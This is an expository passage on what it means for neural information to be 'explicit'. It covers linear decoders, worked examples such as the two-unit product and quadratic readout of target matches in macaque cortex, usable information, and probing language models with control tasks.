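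A linear boundary accepts every pattern on one side, including patterns unlike any that the object produces. DiCarlo and Cox argue that this matters little because a real population of neurons cannot produce most of those patterns. Neurons have minimum and maximum firing rates, and many share inputs, so their activities cannot vary independently.

One could also describe the brain as applying a single, very complicated decision function to the signals from the retina. DiCarlo and Cox accept that the difference between this description and theirs is largely terminological. They prefer to describe a series of transformations followed by a simple decision, both because this matches the series of areas along the visual pathway and because one neuron could make the simple decision by computing "a thresholded sum over weighted synapses". This gives explicitness the cut-off that Kirsh's graded measure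 lacked, since information counts as explicit only if the consumer can extract it by computing one weighted sum and comparing it with a threshold.

DiCarlo and Cox did not know how the brain untangles objects, but they suggested some ways it might. It could spread signals over more neurons, and V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina has ganglion cells. At each stage, neurons could specialise in the patterns most common in the world. They could also learn from timing, because images that arrive in quick succession usually show the same object.

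Other researchers made the single step part of the definition of "explicit". Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein quote two examples in *Decoding the Brain* (2017). In 2010 Misaki and colleagues described linearly decodable information as "directly available information", because a single unit that received the pattern could read it. Kriegeskorte and Kievit say that an area explicitly represents a property if the property can be read out with a linear combination of its neurons' activities. Rust, a co-author of the 2012 review by DiCarlo and colleagues, uses the word in much the same way.

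### A weighted sum and a threshold

Let r be the population activity, a list of N numbers r₁, r₂, …, r_N. A linear decoder has one weight for each unit, which together form the vector w, and a constant c. To distinguish cats from dogs, it computes

w·r + c = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N + c

and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The category is linearly decodable if some w and c give the right answer on new trials, meaning trials that the researcher did not use to choose them. For a quantity such as position, the weighted sum has to come close to the true value.

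"New trials" can mean new responses to the same pictures or responses to new pictures. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain why the difference matters. Suppose a decoder is fitted to responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, then tested on further responses to the same two photographs. It would probably succeed even with signals from the retina, where responses to cats in general are not linearly separable from responses to dogs in general.

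Using more photographs does not solve the problem if the decoder is tested on the same ones it was trained on. In a space with N axes, a flat cut can divide N + 1 points into two groups in any way, unless the points are specially arranged, such as with three on one line. With recordings from 200 neurons and little noise, a linear decoder could therefore sort 201 photographs by labels chosen at random. To show that the category itself is linearly decodable, researchers have to test the decoder on cats and dogs it was not trained on.

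Whether information counts as explicit also depends on the variable being decoded. *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population* (2014) reports that a linear decoder can read the position of a moving object from retinal activity. By this test, the retina represents position explicitly but object identity only implicitly.

Neurons do not respond in exactly the same way each time a picture appears, so the responses to two categories usually overlap. Suppose that the responses to each category follow a normal distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much each unit varies and how strongly the units vary together. If Δμ is the difference between the two mean patterns, the best linear decoder achieves

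d′² = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ

with weights w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. Here d′ is the gap between the two average values of the weighted sum, in standard deviations of its noise. If the categories are equally common, the decoder is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A large decoder weight does not show that a unit carries information about the category. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a case in which a unit that carries no such information still improves the decoder. Suppose unit 1's average response is 2 higher for cats than for dogs, while unit 2's is the same for both. Each unit has a noise variance of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. Unit 1 alone gives a d′ of 2 and an accuracy of 84%. With both units, d′² = 4/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 11.1, so d′ is about 3.3 and the accuracy is 95%. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8, because subtracting unit 2 cancels much of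 the noise in unit 1.

The formula for d′ can miss information when the covariances differ, including information that a linear decoder could use. Suppose a single unit's activity, measured from its resting level, averages 0 for both cats and dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for cats and 3 for dogs. The means are equal, so d′ is 0. But a decoder that answers "dog" whenever the activity is more than about 1.6 from zero, in either direction, is right 74% of the time. Even a linear decoder can reach 62% with a threshold at 1.6, since activity that high usually comes from a dog. This limitation may matter little in some recordings. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) found linear decoders about as accurate as nonlinear ones in several brain regions, and cites an earlier finding that covariances in V1 were roughly equal.

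### Two units and their product

Even without noise, information can be completely present and still fail the linear test. Suppose one unit carries a and another carries b, each either +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Then a is linearly decodable, with weights (1, 0) and c = 0.

The product ab is +1 when the two units match and −1 when they differ. To get it right every time, a linear decoder would have to satisfy four conditions:

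- w₁ + w₂ + c > 0, for a = +1 and b = +1
- −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0, for a = −1 and b = −1
- w₁ − w₂ + c < 0, for a = +1 and b = −1
- −w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, for a = −1 and b = +1

Adding the first two conditions gives 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives 2c < 0. No value of c satisfies both, so ab is not linearly decodable.

Code B, from the example of the face, the house and the lamp, has the same structure if +1 stands for an active unit and −1 for a silent one. Its two units match for a face and differ for a house. By the linear test, code B therefore leaves the object implicit, whereas Steiner's definition gave no definite answer.

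Now add a third unit that receives input from the other two:

r₃ = max(0, a + b − 1)

It is active only when a and b are both +1. With its help, a weighted sum and a constant can recover the product exactly:

ab = −a − b + 4r₃ − 1

| a | b | r₃ | −a − b + 4r₃ − 1 | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | −1 − 1 + 4 − 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 + 1 + 0 − 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 − 1 + 0 − 1 | −1 |
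| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 + 1 + 0 − 1 | +1 |

The third unit adds no information, because a and b determine r₃, but it makes ab explicit by the linear test. The first two units place the four patterns at the corners of a square, with the two matching patterns at opposite corners. The third unit lifts one corner out of the plane of the square, so a tilted plane can separate the matching patterns from the others. A third unit that computed a weighted sum, such as a + b, would not make ab explicit, because all four points would still lie in one plane.

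Besides making ab explicit, the third unit makes the answer to every yes-or-no question about a and b linearly decodable. The four patterns of activity across the three units don't lie in one plane, so a plane can separate them into any two groups. This is partly why spreading signals over many nonlinear neurons can help. But it also shows how easily a decoder can succeed on a small, fixed set of patterns.

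Partial success is also hard to interpret. With only the original two units, a decoder with weights (1, 1) and c = −1 gets ab right for three of the four patterns. That is 75% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing, even though no flat cut separates the two categories. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that in real recordings it is often unclear whether a decoder's errors come from tangled patterns, from noise or from having recorded too few neurons.

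### What could one more neuron read?

The usual argument for the linear test has four steps:

1. A neuron adds up its inputs, each weighted by the strength of a synapse, and fires if the total is high enough.
2. A linear decoder performs the same calculation.
3. So if a linear decoder can recover a variable from a population, one further neuron with the same inputs and weights could signal that variable.
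4. Information that one further neuron could read is ready for use, and so it is explicit.

Step 1 simplifies how neurons work. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) points out that single neurons already compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, so scientists have to discover by experiment how complex a code the brain can read. A sufficiently nonlinear neuron could read ab from a and b without r₃. Information that fails the linear test may therefore still be readable by a single neuron. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, accordingly count information as explicit if any biologically plausible mechanism can read it directly. Besides weighted sums, they allow units that respond most strongly to one pattern and less to patterns further from it.

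To compute the weighted sum in step 3, a neuron would have to receive input from enough of the population, but the neurons that a researcher records may have no target in common. The signs of the weights also matter, because most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit them all. In the example, the unit that carries *a* excites r₃ but has a weight of −1 in the final sum. A brain would probably need an extra inhibitory neuron to reverse the sign, which makes two steps instead of one.

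The comparison to a neuron is even looser with brain scans, because the decoder's inputs are voxels, blocks of tissue often more than 2 millimetres across, and no neuron receives a voxel as input. Ritchie and colleagues note that researchers can decode the orientation of stripes from scans of V1 but still disagree about which feature of the signal makes this possible.

A neuron would also need the right weights. A researcher can calculate them from a record of which picture was on the screen in each trial, but a neuron has to acquire them through development or learning. *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* (2013) calls proposed decoders "existence proofs" that something could retrieve the information. Every readout circuit needs tuning, so the brain probably does not read out every distinction it could. In the three-unit example, the four patterns can be divided into two groups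 in seven ways, and each requires its own weights.

Finally, a neuron adds noise of its own, unlike a decoder on a computer. In the example with cats, dogs and correlated noise, subtracting unit 2 reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. If the readout neuron added another 0.36, its accuracy would be about 88% instead of 95%. A neuron also has less time than a decoder is often given. Researchers often average a neuron's firing over about 200 milliseconds, but DiCarlo and Cox estimate that signals take only about 20 milliseconds to get from one cortical stage to the next.

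The argument therefore supports only the claim that a neuron with these inputs and weights would signal the variable if it were not too noisy. Many researchers also treat successful decoding as strong evidence of what the activity represents. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference "the decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They call linear decoders "informationally greedy" because such decoders exploit any difference between conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, whether or not the brain uses it. They are right that decoding alone cannot show what the brain uses. They also say it cannot show that the information is usable. That is convincing for brain scans but too strong for neurons known to share a target.

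Whether brain areas actually read each other linearly is a separate empirical question. The hypothesis that they do is popular, and one extension of it is that an area keeps its variables along perpendicular directions so that different linear readouts do not interfere. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) reported that direct evidence for readouts of this kind was lacking, and questioned how useful linear decodability is for studying the intermediate stages of flexible thinking.

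### Detectors and clusters

Crick and Koch's 2003 account combines two ideas, and a code can satisfy one without the other. The first is that a small set of neurons acts as a detector for a feature, and the second is that a single further layer could give the right answer. The three-unit example satisfies only the second, because a weighted sum of all three units recovers ab perfectly but no single unit is a detector for it. Knowing a alone or b alone leaves both values of ab equally likely. When r₃ is active, ab must be +1, but when r₃ is silent, ab is still +1 in one case out of three.

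A dedicated detector always passes the linear test, because the decoder can give it a weight of 1 and every other unit a weight of 0. Information spread across a whole population can also pass. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte say that their definition is not limited to "grandmother neurons", imaginary cells that each respond to one person or thing.

DiCarlo and Cox argue that a population of perfect detectors would even be a disadvantage. Textbooks described the ideal neuron in inferior temporal cortex as one that responds to its preferred object whatever the object's position, size or pose. DiCarlo and Cox simulated 500 of these perfect detectors and 500 neurons that tolerated such changes only partly. In both populations, a flat cut could separate the responses to two people's faces, Joe's and Sam's. The perfect detectors responded identically to every image of Joe, so they lost all information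 about his pose. The less tolerant neurons kept that information in a form that could be read out with a different set of weights.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Let x be +1 for Joe and −1 for Sam, and let p be the pose, from −2 (turned fully left) to 2 (turned fully right). Suppose the units respond with

r₁ = x + p and r₂ = x − p.

Their sum, 2x, identifies the face, and their difference, 2p, gives the pose. Neither unit alone can reliably identify the face. For example, r₁ is 1 both for Joe facing forward and for Sam turned fully right.

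This example also shows why linear decodability differs from clustering, in which patterns from the same category lie close together. Joe produces the pattern (−1, 3) when turned fully left and (3, −1) when turned fully right, and these are about 5.7 apart. The patterns for Joe and Sam in the same pose are only about 2.8 apart. Grouping the patterns by similarity would therefore often put Joe with Sam, but a linear decoder separates them without error.

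Tight clusters do not guarantee linear decodability either. If the responses to cats, dogs and birds formed three compact clusters along a straight line, with dogs in the middle, no single flat cut could separate the dogs from the other two.

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, found a similar difference between a computer model and the brain. In the inferior temporal cortex of people and monkeys, responses to living things cluster apart from responses to other objects, and responses to faces form their own cluster. The researchers compared these responses with the internal layers of an artificial network trained on 1.2 million labelled images and found weaker clustering in every layer. They then used a separate set of images to fit linear decoders that picked out living things, faces and bodies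 from the network's last internal layer. Combining the decoders' outputs with the network's own layers produced clustering about as strong as in the cortex. Weighted sums could thus extract these categories from a layer where they clustered much less strongly than in the cortex.

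## What has the linear test found in the brain?

Most of the evidence comes from macaque monkeys, because researchers can record from single neurons in a monkey's visual cortex while the monkey looks at pictures. In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) used 77 pictures of objects from eight categories, such as faces, vehicles and food. They pooled recordings from different sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT) and trained linear decoders on the pooled data. With 256 sites, the decoders identified the right category 94% of the time and the right object 72% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 1.3% for guessing. The decoders also worked when an object appeared at a position or size not used in training.

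Hung and colleagues could read a surprising amount about an object's category and identity from about 100 randomly chosen IT cells, using as little as 12.5 milliseconds of activity. Signals take roughly 20 milliseconds to get from one cortical stage to the next, so a real neuron would have enough time to read this information too. By the linear test, IT therefore represents category and identity explicitly. But the study covered only IT, so it cannot show that category and identity are more explicit there than in earlier visual areas.

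Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase*, recorded about 140 neurons in IT and about 140 in V4, an earlier visual area. Linear decoders could tell natural pictures apart about equally well from either area. When an object changed position or size, or appeared against a different background, decoders fitted to IT recognised it better than decoders fitted to V4. Decoders also told pictures apart less well from IT when the researchers scrambled the pictures in a way that kept their textures but destroyed the objects, while decoding from V4 was much less affected. IT's advantage over V4 is therefore specific to recognising objects across changes in position, size and background.

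DiCarlo and Cox had argued from simulated neurons that IT could become better at recognition without losing information about an object's position, size and pose. Hong and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*. They recorded from hundreds of sites in V4 and IT while monkeys viewed thousands of pictures of objects on unrelated natural backgrounds. Linear decoders recovered every property they measured, including position, more accurately from IT than from V4.

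The result for position is surprising because a linear decoder can read the position of a moving object from the retina. The background probably explains this. If a bright spot is the only thing on the screen, a weighted sum of brightness values can locate it. In a cluttered picture, brightness at one place could belong to the object or to the scenery, so a system has to separate the two before a weighted sum can give the object's position. Position is therefore explicit in the retina for one set of pictures and implicit for another, so researchers who claim that an area represents position explicitly need to specify the pictures.

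### Is this what I was looking for?

None of these studies measured the total information in each area, so they don't show whether IT has more information about objects than V4 or only has it in a better format. Pagan, Urban, Wohl and Rust (2013) published recordings that distinguish these possibilities for a different variable, whether a monkey is looking at its search target. *Neural Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust, 2016) reanalyses the same recordings and proposes how the brain could change the format.

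In each trial, the monkey saw a target picture, then a random number of other pictures, called distractors, and then the target again. It had to keep its eyes still until the target reappeared and then look at a dot on the screen. Each of the four pictures was the target in some blocks of trials and a distractor in others. This gives 16 combinations of picture and target, of which four are matches and 12 are distractors. The correct response depends on both the picture on the screen and the picture in memory, so the monkey's brain has to compare them.

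The researchers recorded 164 neurons in IT and 164 in perirhinal cortex, a neighbouring area that receives signals from IT. They counted each neuron's spikes from 50 to 220 milliseconds after a picture appeared, always before the monkey moved its eyes. They chose equal numbers of matches and distractors for each analysis, so that every picture and every target appeared equally often in both groups.

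They then applied a linear decoder and a maximum-likelihood decoder. The second estimates how probable the observed responses would be for a match and for a distractor, and picks whichever makes them more probable. Since it is not limited to flat cuts, its accuracy gives a rough measure of the total information.

By this measure, IT and perirhinal cortex had about the same total information about matches. A linear decoder could extract nearly all of it from perirhinal cortex, where it performed about as well as the maximum-likelihood decoder did in IT. A linear decoder applied to IT did significantly worse. *The Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual Target Search* (2015), a doctoral thesis on this research, therefore calls the format in perirhinal cortex more "explicit", meaning linearly separable. These results are the most direct evidence that information can become more explicit from one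 brain area to the next without increasing in amount.

Equal totals in two samples of 164 neurons do not prove that the totals in the whole areas are equal. Perirhinal cortex could also receive information about matches from somewhere other than IT. The information appeared earlier in IT, which fits the proposed route from IT to perirhinal cortex, but it would also fit a common source that reached IT first.

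### How squaring can untangle a match

A simplified case shows why a linear decoder does poorly on IT activity. Suppose there are only two pictures, a cup and a shoe. Let x be +1 when the monkey is looking at the cup and −1 when it is looking at the shoe. Let y be +1 when it is looking for the cup and −1 when it is looking for the shoe. Suppose a neuron's activity, relative to its average, is x + y.

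| Looking at | Looking for | x + y | (x + y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Cup | 2 | 4 |
| Shoe | Shoe | −2 | 4 |
| Cup | Shoe | 0 | 0 |
| Shoe | Cup | 0 | 0 |

The neuron's average activity is 0 for both matches and distractors, so no threshold separates them. But its activity varies widely for matches and not at all for distractors. Squaring the activity turns this difference in spread into a difference in average, and a threshold of 2 then gives the right answer every time. This works because (x + y)² = 2 + 2xy, and xy is +1 for a match and −1 for a distractor.

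Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust, in *Maximum Variance Differentiation (MVD) explains the transformation from IT to Perirhinal cortex*, concluded that most of the information about matches in IT takes this form. The 2016 paper extends the idea to a whole population. Its decoder computes

f(r) = m·r + k + Σ λᵢ(eᵢ·r)²

and answers "match" or "distractor" according to the sign of the result. The terms m·r + k are an ordinary linear decoder. Each eᵢ is another set of weights, which produces another weighted sum of the neurons' activities. The method chooses these weights to find sums whose spread differs most between matches and distractors. It then squares each sum and multiplies it by λᵢ, which is positive or negative depending on which answer a large value favours.

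This decoder did significantly better on IT than the linear one and nearly as well as the maximum-likelihood decoder. It also did as well on IT as a linear decoder did on perirhinal cortex. Its calculation takes two layers of neurons, one that squares weighted sums and one that adds up the squares. One cortical area could plausibly do this. Neuroscientists have long used similar squared sums to model some cells in V1.

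Combining the signals with random weights would take far more neurons than choosing the weights. When Pagan and colleagues replaced the chosen sums with 164 random ones and allowed each its own nonlinear function, the result was on average no better than a linear decoder applied directly to IT. Even 1,000 random sums helped only slightly. About 14,000 would be enough in principle to reproduce the quadratic decoder exactly.

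A brain would also have to learn the weights. Pagan and colleagues propose a rule that strengthens a connection when its input and output are active together on a match, and weakens it when this happens on a distractor. The animal could tell which kind of trial it had just seen from its own choice and whether it was rewarded. On simulated responses with the same covariances as the recordings, the rule performed about as well as the quadratic decoder after roughly 1,000 trials.

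Making the match explicit weakened the signals about which picture was on the screen, so they were weaker in perirhinal cortex than in IT. The quadratic model reproduced this loss, although the researchers had not fitted it to do so. The cup and shoe example shows how this can happen. Before squaring, a match with the cup gives 2 and a match with the shoe gives −2, but afterwards both give 4, so the result no longer distinguishes the cup from the shoe. As with Marr's notations, making one kind of information easier to read made another kind harder to read.

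The thesis also reports that the linear format in perirhinal cortex takes time to develop. Neuroscientists usually attribute such a delay to loops of connections that gradually refine the signal. But a model without loops or memory produced the same delay when the researchers applied it to the activity in IT at each moment, because that activity was itself changing.

IT does contain some linear information about matches. Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, trained two monkeys on a harder search, in which the target object could appear at different positions and sizes and on different backgrounds. They found a linearly separable match signal in IT, which also reflected the monkeys' confusions when they made mistakes. The 2013 result is therefore best read as a difference of degree between two areas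 in one task. The quadratic model from the 2013 study also did poorly on combinations of picture and target that the researchers had left out when fitting it. The researchers suspect that 16 combinations were too few, and they do not claim that the model would explain how the brain recognises objects in general.

### Neurons that respond to mixtures

In prefrontal cortex, which helps control behaviour, many neurons respond to several aspects of a task at once. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. The mixing is linear if a neuron adds separate contributions, as the cup-and-shoe neuron does with x + y. It is nonlinear if the neuron's response to one aspect depends on another, as with the earlier unit r₃, which is active only when a and b are both +1.

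*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) analysed recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other. After a delay, it either judged whether a second sequence was the same or looked at the two objects in the order it had seen them. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

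There are more than eight million ways to divide these 24 conditions into two groups. If every neuron only added up contributions from the first object, the second object and the task, the average activity patterns would lie in a space of at most seven dimensions, and flat cuts could make fewer than 5% of those divisions. Nonlinear mixing removes this restriction, and Rigotti and colleagues found that the recorded activity had close to the maximum number of dimensions. With suitable weights, a single neuron receiving input from this population could therefore respond to almost any group of these conditions.

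When the monkeys made mistakes, the number of dimensions fell sharply, even though a decoder could still identify the objects they had seen. This suggests that the mistakes had more to do with how the monkeys' brains combined the information than with forgetting the objects. But the drop in dimensions may not have caused the mistakes, since inattention could have produced both.

Because the neural activity has so many dimensions, the task and the first object pass the linear test, but so do many arbitrary groupings that mean nothing to the monkey.

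### Does a decoder work in a new context?

Bernardi and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, used a stricter test, in which they trained a linear decoder on some conditions and tested it on conditions absent from training. The three-unit example shows how this differs from the ordinary linear test. Its units carry a, b and r₃, and weighted sums can recover both a and the product ab without error. If b is the context and we train a decoder only on patterns with b = +1, a and ab always have the same value in that context, so a decoder for one is also a decoder for the other. The flat cut midway between the two training patterns gives the rule 2a + r₃ − 0.5.

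| Context b | a | r₃ | 2a + r₃ − 0.5 | Decoder's answer | True a | True ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (training) | +1 | 1 | 2.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 (training) | −1 | 0 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 (new) | +1 | 0 | 1.5 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 (new) | −1 | 0 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the new context, the decoder always classifies a correctly and always classifies ab incorrectly. Both variables pass the ordinary linear test, but only a has a format that generalizes to the new context.

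Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to respond to each of four pictures by holding down or releasing a button. Some correct responses earned a reward and others did not. From time to time, the correct responses and the rewards changed for all four pictures at once, without any signal. The monkeys had to infer from the results which of two sets of rules, or contexts, applied. The researchers recorded nearly 1,400 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex.

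Decoders for the context worked on conditions that they had not been trained on, although nothing on the screen indicated the context. Several variables could be decoded in this way at the same time. The activity still had enough dimensions for linear decoders to separate the eight conditions in many of the 35 ways they can be split into two equal groups. So a format that carries over to new conditions can also support many different readouts. The format also changed with events in the task and with how well the monkeys performed.

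Srinath, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli*, found a similar arrangement in monkeys' V4. As an object such as a banana moves across a scene, the population activity moves along a roughly straight line, and a decoder can read the object's position from how far along the line the activity lies. Changes to the background moved the activity roughly perpendicular to this line, so they had little effect on the decoded position. The background also had little effect on people's judgments of the object's position in similar scenes. This arrangement would let the brain read position linearly, but the recordings cannot show that it does.

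Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend testing decoders across other changes too, such as between pictures people see and pictures they imagine. But information can be ready for use even if a decoder fails such a test, because a neuron that has already learned suitable weights in both contexts can read ab. A format that carries over mainly reduces how much an animal has to learn, since weights it learns in one situation also work in new ones.

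### Do nonlinear decoders recover more?

A nonlinear decoder recovers more information about target matches from inferior temporal cortex (IT) than a linear one does. Nonlinear decoders also recover more of the fine detail in natural pictures from the macaque retina, where linear decoders fail to recover it even from more than 1,000 ganglion cells. But for some variables, nonlinear decoders do almost no better than linear ones.

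*Latent computing by biological neural networks* compares linear and nonlinear decoders across up to eight regions of mouse cortex, using recordings from an earlier study. The mice saw one of two signals, waited briefly, and then had to either lick a spout or not lick it. The recordings covered an average of about 3,600 neurons and 1,300 correct trials per mouse. For each region, the researchers compressed the activity to a small number of weighted sums, then used two linear and two nonlinear decoders to tell which kind of trial it was. With only three sums, the linear decoders did slightly better than the nonlinear ones, and with more sums the two were nearly equal. Ten sums or fewer were enough for the best performance in every region and at every stage of the trial.

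A linear decoder can beat a more flexible one only because the flexible one fits chance patterns in the training data, and the researchers explain the small difference this way. The compression may also have favoured the linear decoders, because it selects weighted sums that rise or fall with the variable being decoded. In the cup-and-shoe example, x + y has the same average for matches and distractors, so this method would tend to discard it before the nonlinear decoder could use it. The decoders' similar performance therefore does not rule out further information of the kind that Pagan and colleagues found in IT.

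The choice of variable also matters. On correct trials, trial type determines both what the mouse sees and what it does, and the researchers chose it because many regions probably communicate it to each other. The brain has to combine two other variables to compute whether a picture matches a target, and IT may hold an intermediate stage of that computation. As we might expect, the two studies found that nonlinear decoders had little advantage for trial type in the mouse and a larger one for target matches in the monkey.

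The paper on mouse cortex also gives a theoretical reason to think that a brain could make the results of its computations linearly readable. It proves that in a broad class of model networks, a weighted sum of the neurons' activities can approximate any differentiable function of the network's internal variables. The network may need one more internal variable for this than for a nonlinear readout. The extra variable has much the same role as r₃ in the three-unit example.

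## How does the answer depend on the choice of decoder?

A quadratic decoder reads target matches from IT much better than a linear one does, so whether IT makes matches explicit depends on which decoders the definition allows. The same is true of whether the two units that carry a and b make the product ab explicit, because a decoder that can multiply their activities always gets ab right and no weighted sum of them does.

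Encryption is a more extreme case. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) discuss RSA, a method in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. The public key and the encrypted text together determine the message, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could recover it. Given the public key, the encrypted text therefore carries as much mutual information about the message's topic as the plain text does. Yet an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer can do little better than guess the topic. If someone gives her the private key, the encrypted text stays the same, but she can now apply a decoding function that she couldn't apply before.

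If the sender encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length and never reuses that key, the encrypted file on its own carries no information about the message's contents, so no amount of computation would help an eavesdropper who has only the file.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues build this dependence into a definition. They start from a predictive family V, which is the set of decoders that the consumer may use. Each decoder f takes a value x of the input X and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. It can also take an empty input, written ∅, in which case it has to predict Y without any evidence. The usable information that X gives about Y is

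I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The surprise of a prediction is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the decoder gave to the true value of Y. It is 0 bits if that probability was 1, and 1 bit if it was one half. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any decoder in V can reach, or approach as closely as one likes, when given X. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for decoders given only the empty input. Subtracting H_V(Y|X) from H_V(Y|∅) gives how much X helps the decoders in V predict Y.

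The family V must also include decoders that ignore the input. If a decoder in V makes a prediction for one input, V must contain a decoder that makes that same prediction for every input, including the empty one. This guarantees that usable information is never negative.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information equals the variance in Y that a linear regression explains. Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring the result is very hard, so a decoder with limited time can get plenty of usable information about the product from the primes, but almost none about the primes from the product.

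### One bit or none

Suppose Y is the product ab and X is the activity of the two units, with all four patterns equally common. Since ab is +1 half the time, H_V(Y|∅) is 1 bit. An unrestricted decoder can multiply the two activities to get Y with certainty, so H_V(Y|X) is 0 and the usable information is 1 bit.

For the linear case, let V be the set of logistic regression decoders. Each computes z = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is z if ab is +1 and −z if ab is −1. So m is positive when z has the same sign as ab.

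| a | b | ab | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | w₁ + w₂ + c |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −w₁ − w₂ + c |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −w₁ + w₂ − c |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | w₁ − w₂ − c |

The four values of m add up to zero whatever the weights are, so a decoder can do better on one pattern only by doing worse on others. The surprise, log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ), grows more when m falls below zero than it shrinks when m rises above zero by the same amount. The average surprise is therefore lowest when every m is zero, which means the decoder gives each answer a probability of one half. The average surprise is then 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

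Logistic regression gains nothing here, even though a weighted sum with a threshold gets ab right for three of the four patterns. Logistic regression has to be most confident about the patterns furthest from the threshold, and the furthest one is the pattern it gets wrong. A family that could assign any probability to each side of the threshold would do better. On one side, ab is always +1. The other side holds three patterns, and ab is +1 for one of them, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty over all four patterns is 0.69 bits, so the usable information is 0.31 bits for this family and zero for logistic regression, which means that calling a family of decoders "linear" does not fully specify it.

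Adding the unit r₃ raises the usable information for logistic regression from 0 to 1 bit, because a weighted sum of all three units can now equal ab. The mutual information stays at 1 bit. To see why only the usable information can rise, suppose a system applies processing t to a signal and a decoder f then reads the result. Applying t and then f is itself a way of decoding the original signal. An unrestricted family of decoders already contains this combined decoder, so the processing cannot help it. A linear family does not contain the combined decoder if t is nonlinear, so the processing can make information usable that no decoder in the family could have extracted from the original signal.

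Processing can increase usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, says there is no violation because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality still holds for mutual information and has no counterpart for usable information.

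### A hundred pictures and a hundred neurons

Limiting the decoder to weighted sums does not always make a test strict. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat cut can sort points into two labelled groups. For P points in N dimensions, the number of labellings that some flat cut can produce is

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane (if there are more than two dimensions), and so on. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. For the two-unit example, the missing two are ab and its opposite.

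With 100 neurons and 100 pictures, a flat cut can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings. With 202 pictures it can produce exactly half of them, and with 300 it can produce fewer than one in 100 million. A perfect fit to 100 pictures is therefore no evidence that the labels correspond to something in the activity, but a perfect fit to 300 is strong evidence if there is little noise.

Testing on new pictures solves this problem, because a decoder fitted to random labels will label only about half of them correctly. If a decoder does much better, the old and new pictures must share something that correlates with the label.

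The examples may share something other than the category, though. If a researcher photographed all the cats indoors and all the dogs outdoors, the decoder may have learned to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. This problem is hard to avoid with language, because a new sentence consists mostly of words from the training sentences.

### How strong should a probe be?

Around 2019, researchers were training probes on the internal states of language models to find out what the models had learned about grammar. A typical probe predicted a word's part of speech from the model's activations for that word. Some researchers used linear probes because they wanted to find information that was easy to extract. Others used small neural networks because a model might store useful properties in a nonlinear form.

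Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a strong probe might learn the task itself. To measure this, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

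| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

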